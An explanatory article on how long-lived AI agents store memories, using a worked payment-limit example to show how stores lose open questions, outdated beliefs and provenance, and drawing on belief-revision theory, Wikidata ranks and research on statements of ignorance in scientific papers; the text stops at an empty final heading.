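# How AI agents with long-lived memory record open questions, outdated beliefs and sources

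## What does a long-lived agent remember, and what does it usually leave out?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending messages. Many agents now keep notes after a session ends and act on them weeks or months later. The field of agent memory studies what an agent should write down, how it finds a note again, and when it should change or delete one. Plain facts are easy to record, but an agent may also need to record questions it cannot answer yet, which facts have gone out of date, and where a note came from. Many current designs have no way to record at least one of these.

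A language model has no lasting memory of its own, because ordinary use does not change its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model as a function *f*(*x*) → *ŷ* fixed by training, so any later information must arrive through the input *x*. That input has a maximum length, the context window, and a new session starts with an empty one. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts such a stateless model with an agent, which places the model in a repeating loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting and accumulates state as it goes. The loop may have long pauses. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Always-On Agents*, call an agent "always-on" if its behaviour depends on state from before the current prompt or task. A program can therefore be always-on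 if it runs only once a day and reads its notes, but not if it runs continuously and resets between requests.

An agent's history can be put into the context window in full every time, trained into the model's weights, or kept in an outside store. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the three approaches in *Harness the Memory*. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long dialogues, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.589 when given the full history and 0.561 when it searched stored text. On the longer histories of LongMemEval-S, the full-history score fell to 0.12, while search scored 0.478. Adjusting the weights did worse than search on both (0.379 and 0.25). These are small models, and a larger context window would postpone the drop, but the model would still have to reread everything each time. Another practical reason to keep notes outside the weights is that people can read, correct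 and delete them, as Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Remember*. Most long-lived agents therefore rely on a memory store, meaning lasting records, held outside the model's weights, that an agent writes in one session and reads in later ones.

### Writing, retrieving and using a record

A record passes through three stages on its way to affecting what an agent does: write, retrieve and use. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, give a formal version, which in slightly condensed form reads:

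- write: *M*ₜ₊₁ = *E*(*F*(*M*ₜ, *φ*ₜ))
- retrieve: *m*ₜ = *R*(*M*ₜ, *oₜ*, *Q*)
- use: *aₜ* = *π*(*oₜ*, *m*ₜ, *Q*)

Here *M* is the store and *φ* the raw material of a session, such as tool outputs and reasoning. The operator *F* selects what looks useful, and *E* fits it into the existing store, merging duplicates and resolving conflicts. When the agent faces a task *Q* and an observation *o*, *R* fetches some records *m*, and the agent's policy *π* chooses an action *a* given those records. Later steps cannot use anything *F* discards unless the system has kept the original elsewhere.

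Retrieval usually works by similarity. The system turns each record into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. It embeds the agent's current question the same way and compares the two, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|). The *k* closest records then go into the context window, which is how *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the recall of past episodes. Many systems add a keyword search, which is better at exact names and numbers. Neither method checks whether a record is still true. A note and its later correction concern the same topic and score about equally well, so Han and colleagues argue that long-term agents also need time filters, contradiction checks, and abstention, which means declining to answer when the available information does not settle the matter.

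An agent can store and retrieve a record but still fail to use it. In an example from *Know It, Act on It* (2026), an agent correctly recalls a user's pollen allergy when asked, then ignores it while planning a spring outing. Retrieving more records does not always fix this. Huang and colleagues found that additional records helped models answer questions about the past but hurt their performance on tasks that required a sequence of actions. Their measurements on one model suggest that this happened because its attention shifted from the current situation to the retrieved text.

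Between sessions, many systems also consolidate their memory, usually by having a language model rewrite many records into fewer, shorter ones. Anthropic added scheduled consolidation, called "dreaming", to its hosted agents in May 2026. It reviews past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns and curates the memories, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) distinguishes it from compaction, which shortens one long conversation while it is still going on. Consolidation rules can be crude. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) reprints the instructions of one system, LightMem, which keeps the more recent of two directly conflicting records and deletes the older one.

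### Kinds of memory store

The simplest store is a raw log of everything said and done. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* (2026) reports that ChatGPT can search a user's past chats for specific details, and that since January 2026 it has listed the chats it drew on as sources. Writing to a log discards nothing, and *MEMOIR* (2026) notes that a system can do it without calling a language model. The system instead has to pick out what is relevant when it retrieves from the log.

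Other systems extract short facts and store those. The best-known example is Mem0. Its original design, described in *Mem0* (2025), picked out candidate facts from a conversation, then reconciled them with the store by adding, updating or deleting records. The company dropped the second step in April 2026. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting had sometimes erased important information, so the current version only adds records and keeps an old fact alongside its replacement.

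A summary compresses further. In June 2026 OpenAI began moving ChatGPT to memories that a background process synthesises from past chats, with a summary page that users can read and correct. In a statement that Thurrott (2026) quotes, the company conceded that the older list of saved memories often became stale and could contradict itself. The new process can rewrite a note as time passes. In an example that Android Authority repeats, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement about a past trip once July is over. That works because the note contains a date, whereas a note such as "the limit is 100" doesn't show when it will stop being true.

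Agents that write software often keep notes in text files that the model creates and edits. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a directory for these files, with an instruction to check it before doing anything else and to record progress along the way, because the context window might be reset at any moment. In the company's coding product, Claude decides what to save, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes load at the start of every session, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. The notes have no fixed format, so they can include doubts and to-do items as well as facts. When Claude replaces text with the memory tool's edit command, the old wording is lost unless the surrounding application saves earlier versions.

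Graphs with dates are the most structured kind of memory. They represent people, things and values as points and the relations between them as labelled links. A system such as Zep can also record the period during which each link held, so a value can be superseded, meaning that a newer one replaces it but the old one is kept as history. A language model must process every write to build the graph, and the graph is only as accurate as what the model extracts. Han and colleagues warn that one wrong link can mislead many later searches, and that filling in missing links too eagerly turns uncertain inferences into lasting facts.

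None of these methods is best for every task. Huang and colleagues compared 11 methods, and a graph scored highest on questions about past dialogues (0.648 with the 8-billion-parameter model, against 0.561 for plain similarity search). But it took about 28 seconds per question instead of less than one. On tasks that required understanding a long text as a whole, methods that kept more of the original text often did better.

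The vocabulary for memory in language-model agents comes from earlier work in psychology and cognitive modelling. In 1972, the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished memory for events from memory for facts. Cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R, which are computer models of human thought, later built in similar distinctions. In 2023, MemGPT began moving text between the context window and outside storage, much as an operating system moves data between working memory and disk. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 218 papers from 2023 to 2025, with a sharp acceleration in 2025.

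### The payment limit

Suppose an agent looks after a booking service. In March it reads in an email that the service's payment provider allows 100 requests a minute. Two programs, called workers, send the service's payment requests, and the agent infers that each can safely send 50 a minute. It never learns whether the limit applies per key (the code a program uses to identify itself), per account or per network address. In June the provider lowers the limit to 60.

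A belief is a statement the agent takes to be true and acts on, such as that the provider allows 100 requests. The source of that belief is the email. The agent also believes that two workers at 50 requests each are safe. This belief is an inference from the limit, a sum, and the unstated assumption that nothing else in the company sends requests to the same provider. A dependency is a link showing that one record is based on another, so that a change in the second calls the first into doubt. Provenance is the wider record of where a memory came from and what the agent derived it from.

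A knowledge gap is information that the agent needs and does not have, whether or not anyone has asked about it. How the provider counts requests is one example. If the agent raises that question in March and saves it as a separate record, it also has an open question. Many gaps never become open questions. From June the agent also lacks the new figure, and if no notice reaches it, it has no reason to ask.

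In June the belief about the limit becomes a stale belief, one that the agent once had good reason to hold and that is no longer true. The agent made no mistake when it wrote the note. What happens to the inference is less obvious, because it depends on the question that nobody answered:

| How the provider counts | Requests counted together | March (limit 100) | July (limit 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
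| Per key, one key for each worker | 50 | within the limit | within the limit |
| Per account | 100 | exactly at the limit | 40 over |
| Per address, workers on separate addresses | 50 | within the limit | within the limit |
| Per address, workers on the same address | 100 | exactly at the limit | 40 over |

Leaving the question open did no harm in March because every possible answer led to the same decision. In July, the answer determines whether payments start to fail. An agent that had both the new limit and a record of the open question could slow each worker to 30, which is safe in every row, and ask the provider.

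### What the store holds in July

Whether the agent can recall these things depends largely on what was saved to its store in March. The published instructions for fact-extracting systems show roughly what gets saved. *Mem-T* (2026) defines a fact as a concise, standalone statement, such as that version 2 of some interface is deprecated, with optional start and end times. *Memory-R2* (2026) limits each record to one fact and 20 words. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) tests a prompt that extracts at most six facts from a passage, each under 28 words, though it also attaches a short quotation from the source. *DyadMem* (2026) excludes the assistant's speculation and forbids treating the premise of a question as a fact, so a user's question about whether a shoe is broken isn't recorded as a statement that it is. These rules sensibly keep guesses from being stored as facts, but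 none of their six categories of record fits an unanswered question.

A store that keeps only short factual statements would look roughly like this in July:

| Event | Record in July | What the store has lost |
|---|---|---|
| An email gives the limit as 100 | "The payment provider allows 100 requests per minute." | The email, and any sign that the figure might change |
| The agent infers that two workers are safe | "Two workers sending 50 requests per minute each are safe." | That this was an inference, and what it rested on |
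| The agent does not find out how the provider counts | None | The question |
| The provider lowers the limit to 60 | None, or "The payment provider allows 60 requests per minute." | Any connection with the record about the workers |

The second row is the most troublesome. Mem0 used to ignore much of what an agent said, but it now stores the agent's statements with the same weight as a user's. This change raised its score on questions about what the assistant had said from 46.4 to 98.2 out of 100. That helps users who ask, for example, what the agent booked last week, but it also gives the agent's own inference about the workers the same weight as the email.

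A notice in June does not fix this by itself either. A store that overwrites old values would replace 100 with 60 but leave the sentence about the workers alone, since the new fact does not explicitly contradict it. A store that only adds would keep all three sentences and rely on retrieval and the model to choose between them. Current systems are weak at this. On BEAM, a test with histories of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read), Mem0 reports 88.3 for following preferences and 35.7 for resolving contradictions. If someone asks in July whether both workers can run at full speed, the stored sentence most similar to the question is the one describing them as safe.

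A reader could reconstruct some of the missing information from dates and logs. The sample record in the migration guide, Mem0's *Platform*, has fields for its creation and last update times, so a careful reader could see that the limit dates from March. It has no dedicated source field, only a general field for extra data, which is empty. An earlier Mem0 extraction prompt, also reprinted in *Auto-Dreamer*, included a stock reply for anyone who asked where information came from, "found from publicly available sources on internet". Other designs do better. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session produced a memory. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) labels each record as a fact, a derived state or another type, and separately marks whether the claim is direct, reported or assumed, which would distinguish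 the email from the inference.

Ding and colleagues propose one of the fullest formats. Each record has eight fields: the content, the authority behind it, its scope, whether it may change, its provenance, a link to the decisions it influenced, its type and a timestamp. They find that most systems explicitly represent only the content. The possible types are evidence, preference, policy, skill and executable commitment, so even this format has no type for an open question.

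### Longer runs and fewer checks

These omissions hardly matter for an agent that forgets everything at the end of a task, because it would look up the limit in July and find 60. In an agent with long-lived memory, according to Ding and colleagues, a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence simply because it is retrieved more strongly. Over time, more decisions also come to rest on a record, and some of those decisions produce further records, so errors can build on one another.

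Supervision also matters, because a person who approves each change to the workers may remember the June notice or ask where the figure of 100 came from. As people step back, the memory store has to supply that context. Foster adds that an agent's actions often have effects that are difficult or impossible to undo. Anthropic presents its consolidation feature as a way to let agents handle complex tasks "with minimal steering". In that setting, a sentence such as "two workers are safe" may remain in use for many sessions without being seen by anyone who knows it was a guess.

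Research has so far concentrated on how agents retrieve and write records. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 deal with retrieving records and 200 with writing them. Only 88 deal with auditing how an agent used its memory, and 27 with rolling back decisions that a bad record affected. The survey covers only selected works, but its searches deliberately favoured the neglected topics, so the selection is unlikely to explain the imbalance. Ding and colleagues also consider the objection that the neglect is reasonable, because most of what agents store is disposable and a wrong preference can be overwritten. They accept this for short-lived state. The objection does not apply to permissions, lasting preferences, lists of outstanding tasks, or a request limit that a company's payments depend on.

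## How does an open question differ from a belief held with doubt?

An agent could record uncertainty by storing every statement with a mark of confidence. In the payment example, it could write "the provider counts requests per account" and label the note doubtful. That note picks one answer, and the agent may act on it until it finds a better one. If the agent instead writes "how does the provider count requests?", it commits to no answer and has a reminder to find one. Stockholm University's *A logical account of questions in inquiry* points out that traditional logics of knowledge and belief cannot represent questions, because a question can't be true or false. The same problem affects the theory of belief revision, which studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it receives new information. A 2006 extension of that theory formally represents questions alongside beliefs.

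### Belief sets and entrenchment

The standard version of the theory comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and goes by the name AGM, after their initials. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences *K*, called a belief set. The set has to contain everything that follows logically from it, or in symbols *K* = Cn(*K*), where Cn gives the logical consequences of a set. An agent that believes each of two workers sends 50 requests a minute therefore also believes that together they send 100. Every sentence is either in *K* or outside it, with nothing in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes three ways to change such a set:

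- Expansion adds a sentence *p* and removes nothing: *K* + *p* = Cn(*K* ∪ {*p*}).
- Contraction, written *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p*, along with enough other sentences that the remainder no longer implies it.
- Revision, written *K* ∗ *p*, adds *p* and removes whatever has to go to keep the result consistent.

The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision through the other two operations: *K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*. The agent first gives up any belief that *p* is false, then adds *p*. Let *p* be "the limit is 60". An agent that believes the limit is 100, and that the provider has only one limit at a time, also believes that the limit is not 60. Before adding *p*, it has to drop at least one of those two beliefs, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

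AGM therefore adds a ranking *E*, called epistemic entrenchment. If *q* is more entrenched than *p*, written *p* < *q*, then *q* is more useful in inquiry or deliberation, and the agent should give up *p* more readily. The belief that a provider has one limit at a time supports many of the agent's other conclusions, so it would probably rank above the figure of 100, and the agent would give up the figure. Formally, a belief *q* survives the removal of *p* if *p* < (*p* ∨ *q*), that is, if "*p* or *q*" is more entrenched than *p* alone.

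Strictly speaking, the June change is an update rather than a revision. The encyclopedia uses "revision" for learning something new about the world and "update" for cases where the world itself has changed. One way to update is to attach a time to every sentence. "The limit is 100 in March" and "the limit is 60 in June" don't conflict, so the agent can keep both and give up only the assumption that the March figure still held in June.

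Doubt can enter this theory only through the ranking. A doubtful belief ranks low and is given up early, but until then it is as much a member of *K* as any other. Sentences outside *K* all share the lowest rank, provided *K* is consistent. If "per key", "per account" and "per address" are all outside *K*, they rank the same for an agent that is trying to find out how the provider counts as for one that has never wondered, so the ranking cannot distinguish the two agents. Probabilities allow finer degrees of belief, but both agents could still assign equal probability to the three answers.

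### The lottery case

Olsson and Westlund (2006), in *On the Role of the Research Agenda in Epistemic Change*, argue that knowing someone's beliefs and their ranking before and after a change of mind is not enough to judge whether the change was rational. They call the contrary assumption a "Quinean dogma", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, who described science as a web of statements that people are more or less ready to revise.

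Suppose someone believes that the National Lottery is fair, then learns that the organiser's wife has won the top prize. The news is consistent with a fair lottery, but the person stops taking fairness for granted. If they care about the matter, they should now want to know whether the lottery was rigged. Another person who cares just as much might hear the same news and drop the same belief without wanting to find out. The two could end up with the same beliefs in the same order, although only the first has responded sensibly.

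Olsson and Westlund give two other cases. Someone who is sure that Peter is on the other side of the globe but then sees him walk into his office has an urgent reason to find out what is going on. An astronomer who rescues a theory of planetary motion by adding another epicycle (a small circle on which a planet supposedly moves) should look for independent evidence that the epicycle exists. In each case the agent commits to inquiring further, and neither *K* nor *E* can record that commitment.

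A critic could reply that such commitments belong with an agent's goals, which is true of the wish to know, but a question also depends on beliefs. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a history of the field, notes that some designs for artificial agents already represent desires and intentions separately from beliefs. If open questions were only goals, the lottery case would show only that a rational agent has goals as well as beliefs, which few people would deny. But asking how the provider counts requests against its limit makes sense only if there is a limit, and each new fact can rule out some of the answers. An agent that stores its questions as ordinary goals still needs a rule for adjusting them when its beliefs change.

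### The research agenda

Olsson and Westlund supply part of that rule. They represent an agent's state as a triple ⟨*K*, *E*, *A*⟩, in which *A* is the research agenda, the set of questions that the agent wants to answer. A question is the set of its possible answers, *Q* = {*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ}, and it counts as a *K*-question if it meets two conditions:

- *K* implies that exactly one of the answers is true.
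- *K* does not narrow the choice any further, so every answer in the set is still possible.

In March the agent believes that the provider counts in exactly one of three ways and has no evidence against any of them. The set {per key, per account, per address} is therefore a *K*-question, and the agent can put it on the agenda. Suppose a page on the provider's support site then rules out counting per address.

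Olsson and Westlund reject the rule that an agent should simply delete a question from its agenda when the answer arrives. "Not per address" isn't one of the three listed answers, so the rule would leave the question unchanged. But the agent now believes that the true answer is one of the other two, so the question breaks the second condition and is malformed. Deleting an answered question also leaves no record of it, so nothing later distinguishes a belief that the agent adopted because it wanted to know from one that it picked up by habit.

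Their replacement, truncation, removes answers and keeps the question. When the agent learns *p*, it deletes from every question on the agenda each answer that its beliefs together with *p* rule out:

*Q*/*p* = {*a* ∈ *Q* | *K* ∪ {*p*} does not imply ¬*a*}

The support page narrows the question to two possible answers, {per key, per account}. If the agent then reads in a forum post that the provider counts per account, only {per account} is left. This one-member set stays on the agenda as a settled question, which marks "per account" as a belief the agent had a reason to seek. Olsson and Westlund suggest that such beliefs carry more informational value than others and may also be more entrenched. A fact compatible with every remaining answer, such as the new limit of 60, does not change the question.

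### Withdrawing an answer

Suppose the agent now discovers that the forum post was about a different product, and gives up the belief that the provider counts per account. The settled question {per account} has to leave the agenda, because *K* no longer implies its only answer. Olsson and Westlund don't define contraction in full, but they propose that it must put a question on the agenda that has the withdrawn sentence among its answers. In a stricter version, the agent gives up a belief with respect to a particular rival, and the new question must include both as answers.

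Their basic rule lets the agent reopen too little, because a yes-or-no question such as "does the provider count per account?" would satisfy it. If the agent still trusts the support page, the question is equivalent to {per key, per account}, since "per key" is the only alternative left. If the agent has also lost confidence in the support page, all three answers are possible again, and the yes-or-no question no longer lists them all. Truncation can't restore the missing answers because it has already deleted them.

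In other cases the rule reopens too many questions. The encyclopedia describes a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, and then hears that the book is a historical novel. The reader has a good reason to drop the belief that she had children, but no duty to research her family. Olsson and Westlund make an exception for lost interest when they discuss the lottery, yet their formal rule adds a question after every contraction. An agent that cleared out a thousand old notes would acquire up to a thousand questions. The agent could use settled questions to avoid this, reopening one only when it gives up the belief that answered it, though Olsson and Westlund don't propose this.

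The stricter rule is useful when sources conflict. In June, for example, the agent might read a stranger's comment giving the limit as 60, while the provider's email says 100. AGM requires an agent to accept whatever new information it revises by, so the agent would adopt 60. Under a later variant called semi-revision, it would weigh the new claim against the old one and keep the more credible. If the agent has good reason to think one of the two figures is correct, it could instead give up 100 with respect to 60, put {60, 100} on its agenda, and run the workers at the lower rate until the provider replies.

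*Contraction in Interrogative Belief Revision* (Enqvist, 2010) sets out two requirements for a better rule. First, changes to the agenda should show continuity, meaning that certain long-term research interests stay fixed. An agent that loses its answer about how the provider counts should still be working on that question. Second, giving up a belief should be able to open up new and fruitful hypotheses. Restoring the old list of answers would meet only the first requirement, because it would add nothing new to the list.

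Enqvist meets these requirements with a revised notion of the agent's state, and a construction in the paper's proofs shows how the requirements can be met together. The construction takes a set of hypotheses and forms every combination of true and false that the agent's current theory permits. These combinations always exclude one another and cover all the possibilities, so they form a proper question under any consistent theory. For example, an agent may consider the hypotheses "the provider limits each key" and "the provider limits each account", and believe that exactly one of them holds. Two combinations are then possible. If the agent learns that some providers apply both kinds of limit, and so believes only that at least one hypothesis holds, the hypotheses stay the same but the question gains a third answer, that both hold. Under Olsson and Westlund's definition, the old question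 would leave the agenda, because *K* no longer implies that exactly one of the original two answers is true.

Genot's *Extensive Questions* (2009) instead treats research questions as blueprints for research strategies. Genot proved that the resulting method of updating an agenda is equivalent to Olsson's, so the two give the same outcome in the cases both cover. The claimed advantages are a clearer account of what it means to change an agenda as little as possible, and room for extensions that the original lacked. Enqvist's later thesis, *Interrogative Belief Revision* (2011), is also based on strategies of inquiry and offers a solution for both contraction and revision. This view is attractive for a software agent because a question comes with a plan for answering it. For example, "How does the provider count?" might come with the plan "read the documentation, then write to support".

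### What the theory assumes

Olsson and Westlund's model requires a list of possible answers, but they admit in a footnote that people sometimes ask a question with no idea how it might be answered. If payments fail one night, for example, an agent can ask why without suspecting any cause. Adding "something else" to the list helps when the agent knows a few candidates, since the answers then cover every case. But if the agent knows none, "something else" would be the only answer on the list, and the question would wrongly count as settled by the definition above.

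The model also inherits AGM's assumption that an agent sees every logical consequence of its beliefs. Suppose a log shows that two keys on the same account, used from different addresses, reached the limit together after 100 requests in total. This rules out counting per key, so truncation would remove that answer at once, but a real agent might file the log entry and keep "per key" on its list for months. Levi's interpretation softens the assumption by treating a belief set as what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not it has worked it out. An auditor can apply that standard, but the agent still needs a procedure for meeting it. Almeida and Casals add that belief sets are infinite and that exact revision is intractable in the worst case, so practical systems have to approximate it and lose some of the theory's guarantees.

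Logical closure causes another problem when the agent withdraws "per account". Its belief set contains "not per address", which came from the support page, and "not per key", which followed from the forum post. It cannot keep both, because they would leave "per account" as the only possible answer and the agent would have to believe it again. It should drop "not per key". But AGM treats derived and non-derived beliefs alike and has no internal way to mark where a belief came from, as Almeida and Casals observe, so the result depends entirely on how the agent ranks the two beliefs.

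A belief base avoids this because it contains only the sentences that the agent holds independently, not their logical consequences. In the example it has three members: exactly one of the three answers is right, the provider doesn't count per address, and the provider counts per account. When the agent removes the last of these, "not per key" loses its support and disappears without any further decision. A belief base can also contain a contradiction for a while, so an agent can add a new sentence first and remove the conflict afterwards. Mem0's add-only design in effect carries out the first step and leaves the second to the model that reads the memories.

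Even with a belief base, a question counts as settled once *K* implies an answer. An agent therefore cannot believe that two workers are safe and also keep open the question of whether they are. Yet the astronomer who accepts an extra epicycle for the time being seems to need both the belief and the open question. Olsson and Westlund notice a similar tension with Levi's view that full belief leaves no doubt and so no reason to inquire further. The agent could instead ask a related question, such as whether any other program sends requests to the same provider. Enqvist suggests another solution, that people need not be fully convinced of everything their current theory implies. In practice an agent often has to act before it knows, so it needs a way to adopt an assumption and keep checking it.

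### From the theory to a memory record

A memory store resembles a belief base more than a belief set, because it is finite and nobody has worked out everything that follows from it. In *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, Park (2026) uses this likeness to build an agent memory called Kumiho. Park proves, for a deliberately simple logic, that Kumiho's operations satisfy AGM's main rules for revision and two further rules for belief bases. The software also passed all 49 automated tests of these rules. Kumiho rejects one AGM rule, Recovery, under which removing a belief and then putting it back restores everything that was removed with it. The Cleopatra example shows why someone might reject Recovery. If the reader later learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra had a child after all, they shouldn't automatically go back to believing that she had both a son and a daughter.

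Kumiho never overwrites a record. A new version links to the one it supersedes, and other links show what a conclusion depends on and which evidence it came from. When an assumption fails, the system can list the conclusions that may need review. But none of its six types of memory is for questions, and none of its six types of link connects a question to its answer. Kumiho thus follows the classical theory closely, including the gap that Olsson and Westlund found in it. A developer could add a label for questions, since each item already carries a type such as "fact" or "decision", but the label alone would not narrow a question when evidence arrives or reopen it when its answer fails.

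None of these works specifies how an agent should store its questions. The fields below are inferred from the theory and its difficulties. The entries show the payment question after the agent has withdrawn the forum post's answer.

| Field | Entry | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "How does the provider count requests against its limit?" | Some questions have no list of answers |
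| Assumptions | There is a limit, and the provider counts in one way only | If one of these fails, the question needs rewriting or closing |
| Possible answers | Per key, per account, something else | The agent can look for an action that is safe under all of them |
| Answers ruled out | Per address, according to the support page | The agent can restore this answer if the page proves wrong |
| Status | Open again; a forum post had settled it | The agent can tell a failed answer from a question it never pursued |
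| Priority and next step | High; write to the provider | The question leads to an action |

The list of possible answers could also show the evidence for each. The Stockholm plan proposes separating ignorance from agnosticism. An agent is ignorant if its knowledge is compatible with every answer and too weak to choose between them, and agnostic if it has some evidence for each answer but not enough to decide. An agent with no evidence about how the provider counts should look for a source. If it has two sources that disagree, it should find out which is more reliable.

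Olsson and Westlund leave priorities out of their model, but they suggest that a belief could be more entrenched if it answered a more important question, with some allowance for beliefs that answer several. They don't discuss the risk this would pose for a memory store. Losing a belief that answers an important question is harmful, but so is getting it wrong, so an agent that made such beliefs harder to revise would also need to check them more often.

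Confidence marks are still useful alongside records of open questions. The agent could store "assume the provider counts per key" as a working assumption, mark it as doubtful, and link it to the open question. If it stored only the doubtful assumption, it might leave both workers at full speed in July. The linked question records that "per account" is still possible, so the agent has a reason to slow the workers down while it waits for a reply.

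## How do maintained knowledge bases mark gaps and outdated entries?

Encyclopedia and database editors were marking missing and outdated information long before AI agents had long-lived memory. Wikidata, the database that Wikipedia's language editions share, stores each statement as an item, a property and a value, such as "France", "capital" and "Paris". An editor who has no ordinary value to enter can use one of two special ones. "Unknown value" means a value exists but nobody has established it, as with the date of death of many medieval authors. "No value" means there is none, as with the children of Elizabeth I of England. Leaving the property out implies nothing about whether a value exists.

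An agent could use this scheme to give the payment provider's counting method an "unknown value". The entry would record the assumption behind the question, that the provider has some counting method. It would not list the possible answers or show whether anyone is looking for the right one, so it would mark a knowledge gap without fully recording an open question.

Wikidata also separates outdated statements from mistaken ones. Every statement has a rank: preferred, normal or deprecated. When a request limit falls from 100 to 60 in June, an editor can date both figures and mark 60 as preferred. Simple queries then return only 60, while the older figure stays in the entry as history. The deprecated rank is for statements that editors now think were never right, such as the figure from the forum post that turned out to describe another product.

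Wikipedia consists mostly of prose, so its markers sit inside the text. A link to an unwritten article appears in red, and clicking on it opens an empty page for writing the article. Editors add a "citation needed" tag to a sentence that needs a source, though the sentence may well be true. The tag has a date, and the software lists tagged articles by month so that editors can find the oldest tags. An "as of" template similarly marks statements that are likely to become outdated.

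Such markers are useful only if somebody acts on them. Diomidis Spinellis and Panos Louridas (2008), in *The Collaborative Organization of Knowledge*, studied Wikipedia's edit history and found that most new articles appeared soon after someone first linked to them, usually written by a different editor. They also found that links to missing articles did not multiply faster than editors could write the articles. But the finding about speed covers only articles that were eventually written, so it doesn't show what share of links to missing articles remain unfilled. It also depends on many people coming across the links. An agent's private notes don't have those readers, so a marker there will be left alone unless the agent has a routine for returning to it.

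### Statements of ignorance in scientific papers

Scientific papers have no red links, so researchers admit gaps in ordinary sentences. In *Identifying and classifying goals for scientific knowledge* (2021), Boguslav, Salem and colleagues tried to find those sentences automatically. They define these "statements of ignorance" as statements that knowledge is missing or incomplete, which makes them different from hedges. For example, writing that a protein's exact function "is unknown to date" admits ignorance without hedging, whereas a claim that an effect "can be quite different" in different cells is hedged but leaves no question to answer.

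The team read 736 abstracts on nutrition in pregnancy and sorted the telltale words and phrases into 13 categories by what a researcher would need to do next. Two annotators then marked up 60 full papers. The table shows how many phrases they marked in each category.

| Group | Categories and phrases marked | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered by this work | Same (310) | Check whether the paper really answers it |
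| Levels of evidence | Full unknown (191), explicit question (84), incomplete evidence (3,628), superficial relationship (1,953), probable understanding (749) | Gather more evidence |
| Anomaly | Anomaly or curious finding (501) | See whether the surprise happens again |
| Barriers | Alternative options or controversy (933), difficult task (164), problem or complication (352) | Settle the disagreement, or find a better method |
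| Future opportunities | Future work (535), future prediction (173), important consideration (717) | Plan the next study, or act |

Explicit questions are the rarest category, so a program that looked for question marks would miss nearly all the gaps. Searching for the listed phrases is not enough either, because almost all of them also have uses that don't signal a gap, as when a statistician estimates the "unknown parameters" of a model. The annotators still agreed well, with a score of 87% on which sentences to mark and 78% on the category.

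The researchers trained simple classifiers on these papers and measured them by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of relevant items that get flagged. The sentence classifier scored 0.85 out of 1, and separate classifiers for the 13 categories scored between 0.81 and 0.94. The test and training sentences came from the same 60 papers, so the scores may be lower in other fields.

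A bigger obstacle to using the results is their number. The annotators marked 3,852 of the papers' 7,304 sentences, or just over half. Bibal, Salem and colleagues (2024) found a similar proportion and concluded that a whole field's literature would yield hundreds of thousands of statements or more. Their system for recommending research topics, *RecSOI*, keeps only the five categories most likely to suggest a new project: full unknowns, explicit questions, problems, future work and predictions. These account for about 13% of the phrases in the table. RecSOI then ranks the remaining sentences by how closely they resemble a researcher's own abstracts.

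An agent that saved every doubt would have the same problem. Resemblance between doubts may be a poor guide to which ones matter. For example, "Who runs the payment provider?" and "How does the provider count requests?" both concern the provider, but only the second affects how fast the workers can safely run.

### Gaps that nobody has stated

The classifiers can find a gap only if an author has stated it. *GAPMAP* (Salem, White and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on both extracting stated gaps and inferring unstated ones. The models extracted stated gaps well from paragraphs in biodiversity assessments that were written to describe them. The best F1 score on this text, which contained 657 labelled gaps, was 0.83, from the open model Llama-3.3-70B. On COVID-19 papers, GPT-5 did best but found only 64% of the labelled statements, and GPT-4o found 28%. Those papers often conveyed a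 gap through an odd result or a contrast between numbers, without a word such as "unknown".

To see what an unstated gap looks like, suppose a paper reports that a compound improves a biological marker in mice, and also that the marker is a poor guide to how human patients fare. It follows that nobody yet knows whether the compound helps patients, even if the paper never mentions this. Salem and colleagues collected 212 biomedical paragraphs that ended with such a conclusion and hid the ending. The model had to supply four things:

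- a claim, which is the missing knowledge;
- the grounds, which are the passages that point to it;
- a warrant, which is one sentence explaining how the grounds lead to the claim;
- a label marking the claim as more or less probable.

GPT-5 recovered the hidden gap in 179 of the 212 paragraphs (84%), GPT-4o in 171 and Llama-3.3-70B in 163. The smallest models recovered it in 65 or fewer. All of them needed three worked examples in the prompt. Without those, even GPT-5 produced vague restatements and unsupported guesses. The scoring was generous, since a paragraph counted as a success if any of the model's claims matched the hidden one, and models could add wrong guesses without penalty. Another language model judged the matches.

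In a small survey, 18 authors judged the gaps that GPT-4o inferred from their complete papers. About 83% agreed that the gaps were factually true, but only 56% fully agreed that the questions were still open, and another 26% partly agreed. A real gap in one document can already be closed elsewhere, so records of gaps go out of date just as facts do and need a date and an occasional check.

The format would suit an agent's notes. In March, the grounds would be that the provider limits requests and that the two workers use separate keys. The warrant would be that the safe speed depends on whether the provider counts both keys' requests toward one limit, and the claim would be that nobody has established whether it does. If the agent later moved both workers to one key, it could see from the grounds that the question needed rewriting.

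### A wiki that a language model maintains

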